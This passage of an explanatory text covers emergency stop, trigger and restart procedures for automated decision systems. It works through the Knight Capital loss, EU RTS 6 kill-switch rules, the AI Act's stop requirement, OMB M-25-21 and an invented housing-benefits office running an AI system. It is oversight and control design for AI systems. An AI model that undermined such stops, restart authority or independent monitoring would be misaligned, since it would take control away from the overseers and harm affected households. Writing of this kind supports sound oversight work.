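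Checking the eighth server might have prevented the Knight incident, so a better stop was not the only possible safeguard. The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, which is small beside the $460 million trading loss. A broker that loses that much of its own money has little need for a regulator to require a stop. A benefits office might need such a requirement, because the households it serves bear most of the loss.

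### What regulators require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could only cancel everything.

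ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm doesn't need a single button for all its systems, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them. ESMA recognises that a sudden withdrawal can disrupt the market, and suggests gradual procedures to limit that risk. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing the remaining orders and positions.

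The kill function wouldn't have been enough for Knight, because it only cancels orders that haven't been executed. It couldn't have undone four million trades, and the router would have kept sending new orders until somebody shut it down. Another rule in RTS 6 fits the case better, because it requires the trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff switches it on again. The required alerts, within five seconds of an event, would also have helped, but only if staff knew what to do next. National supervisors don't always apply the same rules in the same way, and ESMA's (2026) briefing on algorithmic trading focuses on areas where their practice has diverged, including controls on orders before they reach the market.

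Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't define a safe state or specify who may restart the system. A supplier can hardly settle these questions alone, because its button may stop the model while the office controls the payment run. AESIA's non-binding guide sensibly recommends combining immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan for restoring the process.

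The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to "safely discontinue" the AI functionality if a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices. An agency without an impact assessment for its AI benefits system would have to switch the system off even if every decision had been correct. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive practices.

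M-25-21 applies only to the AI functionality, not to the whole information system around it, so an agency can switch off the model and keep paying people. This is close to the housing office's safe state.

### What should trigger a stop

Knight's 97 emails led to no action because nobody had decided what should happen when they arrived. A stop trigger needs a limit and a consequence, both set in advance. The limits below are invented.

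| Trigger | Limit | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | One that takes effect | All changes by the system |
| Errors in sampled cases | Four wrong decisions in the weekly audit of 20 | All changes the system makes without an officer's approval |
| Surge in escalations | 250 in a week | New reviews |
| Loss of logs | Ten minutes without a record | All changes by the system |
| Loss of qualified reviewers | Nobody at work who may decide household questions | Reviews of households that have gained or lost a member |

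One prohibited action is enough reason to stop the system because it shows that a control has failed. If the system ends a benefit without an officer's agreement, the office has to stop the system even if the household no longer qualified for the benefit. An attempt that the payment software blocks is less serious, since the control worked. The office should investigate the attempt but can usually keep the system running.

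The error limit has to allow for chance. At the error rates from the earlier audit, 20 sampled cases would include at least four wrong decisions in about 1% of weeks, so with a limit of four the office would stop the system needlessly about once every two years. With a limit of three, that would happen about three times a year. But with a limit of four, the office would be slower to detect a real fault. Even if a fault made one in five accepted decisions wrong, the sample would contain four or more errors in only 59% of weeks, and each week of delay would add 168 wrong decisions. The office could respond to three errors by checking another 20 cases within two days. An officer who sees something odd in the payment file shouldn't wait for the audit.

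A surge in escalations may have a harmless cause, such as a factory closure. But the reviewers can handle only 160 escalated cases a week alongside the audit, so assigning them more reviews will only lengthen the queue. A sudden fall to 20 escalations also needs an explanation, because the software that detects doubtful cases may have broken.

Without logs, the office couldn't find the affected households after a fault. Tallam adopts an old principle of computer security, that a system which can't prevent every breach should at least record breaches reliably. Losing reviewers is similar because the system may work as well as before, but the people who would correct its mistakes are missing. The workflow software should monitor all five triggers independently of the AI system, since a faulty system might also miscount its own errors.

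### Many may stop, few may restart

Any officer in the invented office may stop the system, but only the head, or her deputy when she is away, may order a restart. Restarting the whole system also requires the city auditor's agreement, because it lifts a safeguard. The operator carries out the order but may not give it.

This asymmetry follows from the harm each mistake can do. Suppose the system lowers 40 benefits a day by itself, and a fault makes all of these reductions wrong. At €500 each, this costs €20,000 a day. If halting reductions for a day costs €1,000 in delays and extra work, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault is above 5%. The office would break even if 19 out of 20 stops were needless. A mistaken restart exposes households to the same fault again, and whoever orders it usually has time to look at the evidence first.

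If anybody can stop the system, somebody may stop it too often. An officer might do so because she dislikes the software or wants less work, and after several false alarms her colleagues may take the next one less seriously. The €1,000 may not include these costs. But requiring a manager's permission would also delay justified stops, and an officer who had to prove the fault first might lose time looking for its cause, as Knight's technicians did.

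The office can reduce needless stops in other ways. The software first offers the narrowest plausible scope for a stop, and it records the officer's name and reason. The head reviews each stop on the next working day. She doesn't punish honest mistakes, but she can talk to an officer who repeatedly makes needless stops, such as halting all reductions every Friday.

A small chance of a fault justifies stopping the system only if it can enter a safe state with little harm or disruption. If halting the process could itself injure someone, as with an insulin pump, a fault would have to be much more likely to justify a stop. The organisation should then restrict who can halt the whole process and give everyone else a partial stop, such as switching the pump to a steady dose.

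Each stop also needs its own release. If one officer halts reductions because of the €50 cuts and another halts them because the log has failed, repairing the log must not lift both stops. Factories have a simple version of this rule, in which each worker repairing a machine puts her own padlock on its power switch. A stop shouldn't expire by itself, because time alone doesn't fix the problem that caused it.

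### Restarting step by step

In the invented example, the office discovers the cause on Monday. The supplier had installed an update the previous Tuesday night without telling anyone, and the new version no longer counts a €50 service charge as rent. From Wednesday to Friday, the system processed 600 files and lowered 120 benefits. The office then proceeds in six steps.

1. It preserves the evidence. Before anyone repairs or reinstalls anything, the operator copies the logs, the payment file, the model version and the written limits to a place where he can't alter them. Reinstalling the old version first might erase the only record of what the new one did.

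2. It finds the affected cases by their cause, without waiting for complaints. The 120 reductions are the obvious place to look, but the same error could have hidden an increase in any of the other 480 files. The office also checks a sample from before Tuesday, in case the fault is older than the update.

3. It corrects them. The office restores the earlier amount for all 120 households immediately, then works out what each should receive, starting with those behind on their rent. It doesn't automatically reverse increases from the same three days, since many of them are probably right and the households may already have spent the money.

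4. It tests the fix on the affected files and on older cases with known answers, separately from the live system. It should also ask what else could fail in the same way. In 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk continued to use test data after an exercise. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that particular problem but didn't consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. Here, the office needs to prevent all unannounced updates, not just correct the service charge.

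5. The head authorises resumption in writing. Her order states the cause, the repair, the test results and the operating state in which the system will resume. If nobody has found the cause, she can at most let the system assist with reading files, because a fault that disappeared by itself may return in the same way.

6. The system resumes in a more restricted state. For the first few weeks, an officer approves every change of amount, including those below €50. RTS 6 takes a similar approach to new trading algorithms, which firms must introduce with cautious limits and closer monitoring. The head restores the old state only when finished cases support it.

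The office can restart the system before it has corrected every amount if it has found the affected households and restored their payments. Waiting for the last correction would prolong the harm to households whose increases are on hold. But the office needs enough officers to approve new changes while others are still correcting the old ones.

### Drills and work by hand

The harm a fault does before a stop takes effect depends on three delays: the time to notice the fault, the time to decide to stop, and the time for the halt to work. A drill should measure each separately because they need different remedies. Knight's senior staff noticed the positions early, so a faster alert at the opening would have helped less than a rule for disconnecting the router.

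RTS 6 requires firms to test their continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting down an algorithm. They must also test their contact procedures outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. The housing office could hold its drill on a Friday afternoon without warning. In the drill, an officer finds a suspicious change to a test household and halts all reductions, and an operator tries to restart the system without an order. The office then checks whether the change stayed out of Monday's file, whether other households' payments remained in it, and whether the restart attempt failed.

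Part of the drill has to be run on the live system, because testing a copy can't establish whether the live button works. This carries some risk, but halting reductions for an hour does little harm because existing payments continue. The equivalent test on an insulin pump would need another source of insulin beside the patient.

The office must also be able to work by hand during a stop. The three reviewers have only 90 hours a week between them, so most reviews have to wait. Suppose 100 households can't wait, for example because their rent has gone up. Their reviews take 50 hours, and reconsidering the 120 reductions takes another 60. The reviewers are 20 hours short even if they suspend the weekly audit and leave the older escalated cases alone. The head therefore needs other officers who can step in, and a list of the cases to review first.

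Those officers need practice working without the system, because someone who has spent two years only confirming its proposals may no longer be able to calculate a benefit from a rent form and payslips. The office could have each officer decide a few files a month without the system and record how long each one takes, to check whether half an hour per case is still realistic.

A long stop also makes the restart harder. After one week, about 900 postponed reviews are waiting, in addition to the usual 1,000. If the office ran all 1,900 in one week and 18% led to an escalation, the reviewers would receive about 340 cases. The office should therefore spread the postponed reviews over several months and test beforehand how the workflow handles a surge. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The housing office's test would have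 to include the reviewers, because the software could probably process 2,000 files in a week without difficulty.
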